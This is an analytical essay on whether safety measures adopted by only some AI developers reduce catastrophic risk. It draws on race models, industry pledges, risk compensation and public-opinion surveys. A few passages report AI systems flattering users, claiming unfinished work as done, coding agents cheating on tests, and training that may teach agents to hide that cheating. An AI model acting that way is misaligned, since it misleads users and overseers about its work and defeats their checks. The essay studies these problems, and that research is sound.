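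Competition for customers could spread safety measures without any agreement between developers. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has also created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. The argument has some merit, because people who pay for a model complain when it flatters them or claims to have finished work that it hasn't done. The developer then hurries to fix the problem, sometimes within days, and once one company has a fix, its competitors need one too.

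Critics of relying on a race to the top accept all this, but reply that pressure on companies to be safer doesn't ensure that every company is safe. Competition may raise the average standard while one developer stays far below it. It also rewards companies for fixing faults that customers run into, and these don't include the rare disasters that most worry people in AI safety.

Customers are bad at judging the risk of rare disasters because careless and careful developers usually have the same record. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.01% chance. After five years, there is a 95% chance that the careless developer has caused no catastrophe and its record looks just like the careful one's. If the careful developer's precautions make its model slower or more expensive, customers have a reason to leave and no experience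 that would give them a reason to stay. Developers can't expect to learn much from their own records either.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview with Lawfare that a lot of what passes for AI safety is what he calls brand safety, or keeping a model from saying things that offend customers or the government. He considers this a watered-down version of the real problem, that an AI system working towards large goals of its own might act against people's interests.

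Market pressure helps when the same flaw causes both everyday annoyances and rare disasters. A coding agent that cheats on small tests irritates its users, and it might also do serious damage to pass a big one, as OpenAI's agents did on a modest scale in July 2026. If a developer eliminates the cheating, everyone benefits. But training may only teach the agent to hide it, as Karnofsky warned, and customers would reward hidden cheating as much as real improvement because they can't tell the difference.

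### Ten people inside a careless company

Some of a careless developer's own staff might introduce safety measures even if rivals and customers can't persuade it to. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research imagines a rushed company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do, but they have little influence over their bosses. Like many start-ups, the company mostly lets staff work as they choose, so the ten can introduce safety measures as long as tolerating the ten is less trouble than firing them.

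The ten won't get much computing power, so their measures have to use little of it. The measures also can't make their colleagues' work harder, because colleagues will undo any that do. The ten can use methods as complicated as they like, provided that the complications stay inside their own team. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and that ten is much better than none.

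The earlier example of five developers shows how much the ten employees might reduce the total risk. With four adopters and independent failures, that risk was 26.2%. If the employees lower the careless fifth developer's risk from 20% to only 15%, the total falls by 4.6 percentage points, to 21.6%. Making one of the four careful developers perfectly safe would lower it by just 1.5 points. With nested failures, the ten employees would lower the total by five points, while making a careful developer perfectly safe would not change it.

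People outside the company can also help, and Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside it than inside during the dangerous period. He wants them to do exportable research, which a careless developer can adopt with little effort. If the careless company is the clear leader, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize such research over making their own models safer. If it is one of several equals, he thinks its worried employees should focus on preventing a disaster there and leave research for the public to people at other companies. In either case, a careful developer's work can have value even if its own models never matter.

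Shlegeris's readers argued about how much the ten researchers could do. He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter who had persuaded him to use that figure explained that ten out of about a thousand researchers would suggest 1%, but that the team could get more because some of its projects would be useful to the company for other reasons. Rohin, a commenter who drew on experience at Google, also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%, because safety staff don't train the largest models and the company presumably values their work less than other researchers' work. If the company had 100,000 chips, the team would get 3,000 under the first estimate and 300 under the second.

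Another reader thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its team for aligning superintelligent systems, and doubted that a company in a hurry would give so much to people working on something it didn't care about. But Rohin didn't think the figure mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

His main objection was that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. Even asking colleagues for information takes up their time, and in a large, fast-moving company information spreads poorly unless somebody works at it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as reviewing after the fact how the company has used its own models. He also thought that a well-chosen group might achieve something, but that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't. Shlegeris conceded in the discussion that some of the ten would need unusual energy and political skill.

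Other commenters worried that the company might exclude the ten. Its leaders could keep teams apart for secrecy, run the most dangerous project with a few trusted people, or decide that employees who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. The company might also stop the ten from publishing evidence of danger. Another worry was that the ten might leave. One commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they resigned, though others disputed how many had left for that reason. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff.

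Nobody has tested the scenario. The commenters who know large companies best were among the more doubtful, though they mostly disputed how much ten people could achieve. A careless company might have a safety measure that ten people can run with 0.3% of the computing power, but it won't have one that requires the chief executive's support.

### The price of a measure

Across all these channels, the measures that spread have been cheap, easy to copy or useful to the product. Publishing a framework takes some staff time. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer and more pleasant to use. Classifiers against biological weapons cost more, but they block few ordinary customers, and Anthropic found it could run them alone at a reasonable cost.

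Making a safety measure cheaper can reduce total risk more than making it more effective. In an invented example, five developers will give up at most 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5% of their revenue for a safety measure, and each starts with an independent 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. If a perfect measure costs 4% of revenue, two of them adopt it, and the total risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 49%. If a measure that only halves the risk costs 0.5%, all five adopt it, and the total risk is 41%. The cheaper measure also leaves less total risk if failures are nested, as in the earlier comparison. Someone who wants to protect the world from the least careful developer should therefore put a lot of effort into making existing measures cheaper. However, the cheap measures may all share a flaw, as Dung and Mai found with the cheapest alignment techniques.

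Demanding protections have hardly spread. To keep the best-equipped governments from stealing its models, a company would need security that the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible", and that would probably require help from national security agencies. Customers wouldn't notice the added security, and Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that standard within about two years without pausing development or slowing down just as much.

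Even ordinary caution takes time. The forum post *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* describes how a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next model. The post says that OpenAI responded to this pressure by shortening its testing before release.

Evidence of danger could make rivals more willing to adopt safety measures. Anthropic had hoped that announcing a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act. In practice the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models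 are already out.

The remaining option is law, which can require the same safety measures of every company, so that none loses customers by adopting them. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores makes this case in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He writes that when some companies skip safety steps and reach the market first, their competitors feel pressure to do the same, and that the state has already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity by setting minimum standards.

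But if Karnofsky is right that lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, they won't require an expensive measure until some company has shown that it is practical, and companies won't adopt it until the law makes their rivals adopt it too. One careful developer can sometimes break this deadlock by going first at its own expense, roughly as Anthropic did with its classifiers. No developer has yet done the same for security against the most capable states.

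## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

A classifier against biological weapons can spread because rivals lose little by copying it, but a developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals straight away. Those rivals might speed up, carry on as before, or slow down a little themselves. The argument's last premise assumes that they won't slow down, and many people who warn against acting alone also fear that they will speed up.

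### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

Later writers still build on the simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which depends on chance, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

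Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. How much a loser gets from a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between the teams. With no enmity, a rival's success is worth 1 to the loser too, and with an enmity of 1 it is worth 0, the same as a disaster.

Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1, capability ranges from 0 to 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Skill can then count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. It wins one time in five, and when it does, a disaster is one percentage point more likely.

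At a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts safety gains 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.004, from the extra chance of winning. It loses 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, from the extra danger, so it benefits overall. The net benefit disappears at 0.4, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002. All five teams therefore end up at 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. This is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

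Teams take more care when there are fewer of them or when they are friendlier. With three teams the risk is 33%, and with two it is zero. With five teams and half the enmity, it is 20%. More surprisingly, the risk rises from 60% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

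Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate how much one careful team would reduce the risk, but we can do so from their assumptions. Suppose one of the five teams commits to complete safety and the others stay at 0.4. The careful team's chance of winning drops from 20% to 3.4%, so the risk falls only from 60% to 58%. If complete safety didn't slow the team down, it would still have a 20% chance of winning, and the risk would fall to 48%.

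But the other four raise their safety from 0.4 to about 0.48, because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster. The total risk falls to 50%, almost exactly what it would be if the careful team had left the race.

If four teams commit to complete safety, the fifth needs to gamble less against such slow rivals, so it chooses a safety level of 0.7. It then wins 35% of the time, and the total risk is 10.5%. Even if it stayed at 0.4, the risk would be 30%, half of what it was when nobody held back. So partial adoption greatly reduces the risk in this race, although it gives the careless team an advantage.

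This result depends on the race ending with the first powerful AI, so that a loser can't finish its own system six months later and cause a disaster with it. The 10.5% is therefore little comfort if Yudkowsky is right that more developers keep arriving, unless the careful winner can use its system to stop the others or protect against them.

### When two firms can slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each move at any speed, from a pause to a full race, and change it at any time in response to the other. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed.

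A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. It could then come at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm is still tempted to race, because its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for when the firms advance no faster than safety does.

Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Firms that pace move at the speed of safety, which is a fraction g of their top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, which is more because its rival's capability is still growing at the slower speed.

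Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as attractive as it really is.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; two firms level with the safety threshold can't keep pacing |
| Between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

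In the top row, the firms would rather race together than pace together, and if they also care little enough about the distant future, racing forever is the only possible outcome. In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but if one will race regardless, the other does better to race too. In the bottom row, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

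Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. When α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and 0.25 and 0.5 if it advances at three quarters of that speed. If the hazard stays at 0.4 everywhere above the threshold, racing is the only lasting outcome at the slower rate of safety progress, but pacing becomes possible at the faster rate. So a careful developer whose safety research helps everyone may make it easier for its rivals to slow down.

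Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger. They give no figure for the risk that one firm's restraint removes, but their assumptions imply that if the firms are level and one pauses while the other races, the danger is the same as if both had raced. In this case, as with nested failures, the pessimists are right that partial success is worth nothing.

A firm that is ahead can do more. In one example, the leader is level with the safety threshold and has a small lead. It slows to the speed at which safety advances while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, no disaster happens. If the rival races on and the leader joins it, the slowdown only delays the danger. After one unit of the model's time, the chance of a disaster is 64% instead of 80%, but after two units it is above 99% either way.

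In that example, if the leader slows down and the rival doesn't follow, the leader's expected profits are about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If the rival does follow, they are about 7% higher. A leader that cared only about profit should therefore try slowing down if it saw at least a 17% chance that its rival would follow. The profits and risks in the example are invented, so no company could use these numbers directly, but the example shows that a firm can sensibly slow down first without being confident that others will join.

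A leader can also be too late to benefit from slowing down. If it is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost profit, so it does better to keep racing.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide its newest models for six months, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that cheated could then build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. This effect of secrecy is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowledge, because their teams choose once and can't reward or punish each other afterwards.

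Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that the danger of a catastrophe makes rivals hold back. In the race Tan describes, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally whoever causes it. A country or company that waits still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe, and it gets almost nothing if the rival succeeds. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision about when to deploy. Tan also finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of cases in which the players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

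The two papers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent keeps accelerating by default. This is close to assuming the point in dispute, so Tan's result shows what follows if rivals won't slow down but gives little reason to think they won't.

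### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan gives figures for a race between three laboratories during the takeoff described earlier. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. At full speed, each spends half, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three laboratories together, each would spend only 0.06%, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

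A slower takeoff is safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime, and what people learn reduces the risk from every later AI system. If nobody learned anything, slowing down would only mean more months with dangerous systems, so the laboratories would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, a laboratory requires a reduction of 0.25 hundredths on the hazard scale used earlier, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires about 8.3 hundredths, 33 times as much.

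Each laboratory counts only the third of the harm from its own speed that it bears itself, which accounts for 0.5 of the difference. The other 7.5 comes from competition for a commercial prize. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33% if all three are level.

Neither cause explains the racing by itself. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If each laboratory instead counted all the harm its speed causes but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap in risk if Gan removes it first and 39% if he removes it second. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, those shares fall to 69% and 20%.

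Gan infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, which weakens this explanation. He assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. Anything else that makes laboratories hurry, such as not believing in the danger, would show up in his figures as a stronger contest.

Gan calculates what happens if one laboratory alone cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set. The other two slow down as well, from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. He emphasises that this reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but that isn't far below a proportional share for one laboratory out of three. Measured as hazard instead of probability, the reduction is about 40% of the common rule's.

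Most of the 18-point fall comes from the careful laboratory's own restraint. If its rivals had kept racing at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%. The table compares this with the earlier race between five teams.

| Total risk of disaster | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 60% | 75% |
| One developer holds back and rivals don't react | 58% | 61% |
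| One developer holds back and rivals react | 50% | 57% |
| Everybody holds back | 0% | 6% |

In both models, rivals respond to one developer's restraint by becoming more careful themselves, which makes the restraint more valuable. They won't always do this. When one of Gan's laboratories falls behind, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but extra speed also raises its chance of winning by more. With five laboratories, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than 15 times what each laboratory would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

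Gan's figures also assume that the laboratories are equally dangerous and that their failures add up. If failures were nested, one laboratory's restraint would achieve much less. Perhaps no government would wait 69 months, either. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the risk would be 47%, only ten percentage points lower than if one laboratory held back alone.

### Making the prize smaller

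If rivals race because the winner gets so much, sharing the prize should make them more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, in which companies promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as lowering the enmity between the teams.

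Suppose the five teams pledge half the prize to causes that each values 80% as much as having the money. Their enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.56, so they raise their safety from 0.4 to 0.72 and the risk falls from 60% to 28%. Bova and colleagues find that some pledges would in theory make every team choose complete safety and still leave them all better off.

One version of a pledge to give away profits takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so four signatures out of five would change nothing. Partial adoption is worth nothing in this case, but the designers chose that deliberately. It lets a company sign early without fear of being the only one that gives its profits away. A careful developer could similarly promise to slow down once its rivals do, though somebody would have to check that they had.

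Gan finds that the contest would also end if every laboratory published its capability research immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. He doesn't claim that real open-source releases would have this effect. Companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use whatever the companies publish.

### Developers that want to race

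All these models assume that developers understand the danger and race anyway because of what their rivals might do. Holden Karnofsky thinks this is mostly wrong. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that many people in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks. Others may accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

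He expects such rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and ambitious recruits would join them instead. He also thinks that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, because others would get the investment and much of the talent.

Karnofsky's view supports the premise that rivals won't slow down, but it also weakens the fear that they will speed up. A company that is already going as fast as it can has little room to speed up, except by using staff and money it picks up from the developer that slowed down. Karnofsky said that progress would be somewhat slower with fewer people working on it, and that he would like that if nothing else changed. He thinks a withdrawal would still do harm on balance, because a company that left the frontier could no longer develop cheap safety measures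 for others to copy.

Gan's model gives some support to the idea that disbelief in the risk can cause a race by itself. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the three laboratories race at least as fast as he assumes, even with no prize for speed. A laboratory that wrongly believed the risk was that low would have the same reasons to hurry. A rule that applied to every laboratory would still slow it down, but it would see the rule as a burden imposed because of other people's fears, and an offer of mutual restraint wouldn't tempt it.

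Since the interview, many people inside the companies have described something closer to a coordination problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' petition, blamed competitive pressure and said the world didn't yet have the tools to slow AI development deliberately. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The petition doesn't refute Karnofsky, since people who want to race wouldn't sign it. It suggests that some developers would slow down if others did and some wouldn't. An offer of mutual restraint could then work between two or three of the leading companies while another developer kept racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that would hold back the frontier only until the racing developer caught up.

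### Pledges and replies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace and leave the world less safe. By Gan's figures, a lone slowdown makes the world considerably safer, but he assumes that every laboratory is equally dangerous, while Anthropic assumed that the developer pausing would be one of the safer ones.

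Suppose a careful developer has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones each have an independent 30% risk. The total risk is 53.5%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 51%. But if its absence raises each rival's risk from 30% to 32%, the total rises to 53.8%. The safer a developer is, the less risk it removes by stopping, and the more easily its rivals' reaction can cancel that benefit. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for a developer that is much safer than the rest, though a company isn't the best judge of its own relative safety.

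The argument is also no objection to developers slowing down together, which Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes him as saying that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that Anthropic had sought a middle way between not building the technology and building it recklessly, and that he had become convinced the risks required more prudence.

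The one step that Anthropic took alone would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and access similar to that of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right."

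So at least one rival promised almost immediately to match a careful developer's step. But the step barely slows a developer down, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Musk's didn't mention any specific policy. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep up the pace. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible public share sale, and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. Altman, however, said that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year and called doing so "ill-advised" given the growing concern about safety.

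The evaluators may matter more than their low cost suggests. Fudenberg and Koh argue that evaluators inside a company can reveal its progress before it releases anything, which gives it less time to cheat on an agreement to slow down. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals, or someone they trust, how far the company had got. Evaluators who report only on safety practices wouldn't help much with that.

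Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would keep dangerous models away from criminals for a time, but it could also make a real slowdown harder to agree on, because rivals would know less about each other's best systems.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, but OpenAI and two Chinese developers had strong models of their own by August. These dates give no obvious sign that anyone waited for Anthropic. They also don't show that anyone hurried because Anthropic held back, since all these models must have been in development for some time. Holding back a finished model is also a much weaker test than holding back research, because Anthropic could keep using the model internally.

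On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. It is some progress that xAI and Meta signed the same document as Anthropic, given how differently the three had treated the European code. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

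In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54% if such an agreement led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. That is a large improvement for an agreement that doesn't limit speed. But the laboratories would also move faster, raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could still use. With 25% still used for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

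Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive, even though no one has to slow down for that to happen. If the same work yields 25% more safety knowledge, the risk at the old pace falls from 75% to 63%. Racing is then less dangerous, so the laboratories speed up, and the risk rises to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, this increase in speed cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain.

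## When partial success makes things worse

Gan's laboratories speed up enough to cancel only part of the gain from better safety research. If they cancelled more than all of it, the research would do harm. The claim that partial success does harm is much stronger than the claim that it is worth nothing. Someone who thinks a safety measure does net harm should want developers to drop it, while someone who thinks it is worthless has no reason to oppose it, except that the money could go elsewhere. The claim of harm also needs more support, because it requires a side effect larger than the measure's direct benefit.

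### The dangerous valley

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe how a partly effective measure could increase the risk from a single developer. If a system is so badly aligned that disaster is likely, even a selfish developer won't release it, because the developer would suffer too. If the system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and little goes wrong. They call the range between these the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit.

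The valley exists because a developer collects much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $1 billion from a release and lose $20 billion in a disaster. It will release the system if the chance of disaster is below 5%. If society would gain $5 billion and lose $1 trillion, the release is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 0.5%. If a training method lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have held back, with a 4% chance of disaster.

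A developer that already accepts some risk may respond to a safety improvement by deploying more. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of disaster per deployment from 10% to 4%, and the developer then makes three deployments instead of one. If the deployments fail independently, the total risk is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, which is higher than the original 10% even though each deployment is less than half as dangerous.

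With two deployments, the total risk would have been only 7.8%. The measure does harm if it leads to more than about 2.6 times as many deployments. A measure that cut the risk to 1% would have to lead to more than ten times as many to do harm. Nested failures remove the problem in this example, because three deployments that can only fail together carry the same 4% risk as one.

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. The forum post *notes on risk compensation* models it with one developer, which chooses how much capability C to deploy after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and any other outcome at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no dangerous capability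 if S is less than k.

If k is zero, the developer responds to every improvement in safety by adding just enough capability to keep the risk at 63%. If k is positive, which is more typical according to the post, safety work raises the risk. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on useful capability and then when capability above 3 brings the developer no further benefit.

| Safety work (S) | Risk with no limit on capability | Risk with a limit of 3 |
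|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 62% | 10% |

Aviation probably followed the pattern in the last column. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and hardly anyone would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough for more people to die in crashes, and later ones made it safe.

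Studies of real behaviour disagree about how large the effect is. According to the post, Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies in other areas found that people offset little or none of the safety gain. The evidence for a large effect seems to be strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where going slightly faster can win a race, while an ordinary driver gains much less from speeding. AI developers competing for a large prize may be more like the racing drivers, but none of these studies looked at decisions about releasing AI models.

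A commenter replied that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to relax, and safety work simply helps. The post's author agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought this could well change. It had changed a little by 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do. A safeguard that made Anthropic comfortable with a general release could have put the model in the valley.

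*when is ai safety research harmful*, another forum post, argues that the problem is milder if safety failures are continuous, presumably meaning that an almost safe system does only a little damage. The problem is worst if an almost safe system can still kill everyone.

Guest and colleagues suggest bringing the developer's decision closer to society's interests. A regulator could license risky systems and block releases the developer wants to make. A windfall clause would also help. Governments could also limit access to large amounts of computing power, and better security could stop reckless people from stealing and deploying a model. Both measures reduce the number of actors who can push everyone into the valley, but they may also concentrate power.

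### Faster progress and bad owners

Alignment research can also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem, and they tentatively expect it to do more harm than the valley. For example, training on people's ratings made GPT-4 more useful, which probably brought OpenAI more customers and more money for its next model. Useful models also help researchers build better ones.

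Some safety findings directly help make AI more capable. The developers of one method for handling longer texts wrote that they couldn't have done it without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental help matters much, since so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose. They recommend funding work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI, and sometimes sharing a finding that helps both safety and capabilities only with people who work on safeguards. That would make the finding harder for other scientists to check.

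The "bad principal problem" is that a well-aligned system obeys its owner, who may be a tyrant or a criminal. Herd has a similar worry about obedient systems. The remedies are mostly limits on who can train or obtain powerful models. However, a model aligned to a responsible developer is more likely to refuse a criminal customer.

Guest and colleagues are still confident that people can avoid or reduce these problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial overall. This is a judgement, because their paper doesn't estimate how large any of the effects are.

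### Postponing a failure that will happen anyway

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go much further in *AI Safety*, arguing that, on certain assumptions, safety measures are themselves dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Safety measures for AI may likewise postpone the first serious failure until systems are more powerful.

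The argument assumes that a serious failure will happen, that a failure is worse the more powerful AI is, and that safety measures raise AI's expected power at the first failure. If these assumptions hold, safety measures make the expected outcome worse, and we shouldn't use them.

The claim that failure is certain is hard to accept. Suppose a measure might prevent a failure altogether, but would otherwise postpone it and make it three times as harmful. The measure reduces expected harm if its chance of preventing the failure is better than two in three. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to keep improving faster than the danger grows. They think this unlikely because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect safety requires fine control, which destruction doesn't. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will last forever, but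 they don't show that failure is certain.

The argument also weakens if AI could already kill everyone, because postponing the failure would then give people more years to live without making the outcome much worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they suggest that AI might do even worse things than kill us all.

This argument is weaker against partial adoption than against universal adoption. If four of five developers adopt a measure that postpones failure, the fifth may still have its accident early, while its systems are weak. The world would then get an early warning without four more accidents. The argument also doesn't apply to measures that limit the damage from a failure.

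### False reassurance

Partial success in AI safety may do harm if it hides an early warning. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved so blatantly that many more people became aware of alignment problems. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft hadn't used existing training methods, which could have hidden the misbehavior. Those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved chatbot could have made people think the problem was solved.

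The same worry applies to visible safety work at a few companies. If voters and politicians see safety teams, published policies and outside evaluators, they may conclude that the industry is managing the risks and lose interest in binding rules. The careless fifth developer would then benefit from the good reputation of the other four. This would do net harm only if the lost rules would have prevented more harm than the safety work does.

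In the forum post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt makes a version of this case against working on safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He thinks that looking serious about safety helps these companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. A commenter replied that if a safety-minded person turned down the job, somebody less skilled and less worried would take it, and the company would go on advertising its safety work almost as effectively. Benjamin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that lists such jobs, also disagreed and said that working at these companies could be the best step for some readers. None of them offered data on what the public or lawmakers conclude from the companies' safety work.

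Surveys offer some indirect evidence. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven, and people who trusted technology firms were not significantly more or less likely to support it. This is mildly reassuring, because any trust the companies gained from safety work might not reduce public support for regulation. But people who thought AI was riskier supported regulation more, so safety work could still reduce support by making AI seem less dangerous.

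*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in its survey that the link between trust in companies and views on stronger regulation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for perceived risk. This suggests that trust affects those views mainly by changing how risky AI seems. Both findings are correlations, and neither study tested whether seeing a company's safety work changes anyone's view of regulation. Researchers could test this by showing some people a real safety announcement and others an unrelated one, then asking both groups about specific laws.

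The history of safety frameworks counts against the worry that partial success makes things worse. Anthropic's public safety framework gave lawmakers in Europe, California and New York something to require of other companies. The same example may have made modest laws easier to pass and stricter ones seem less urgent, but I know of no evidence that it did.

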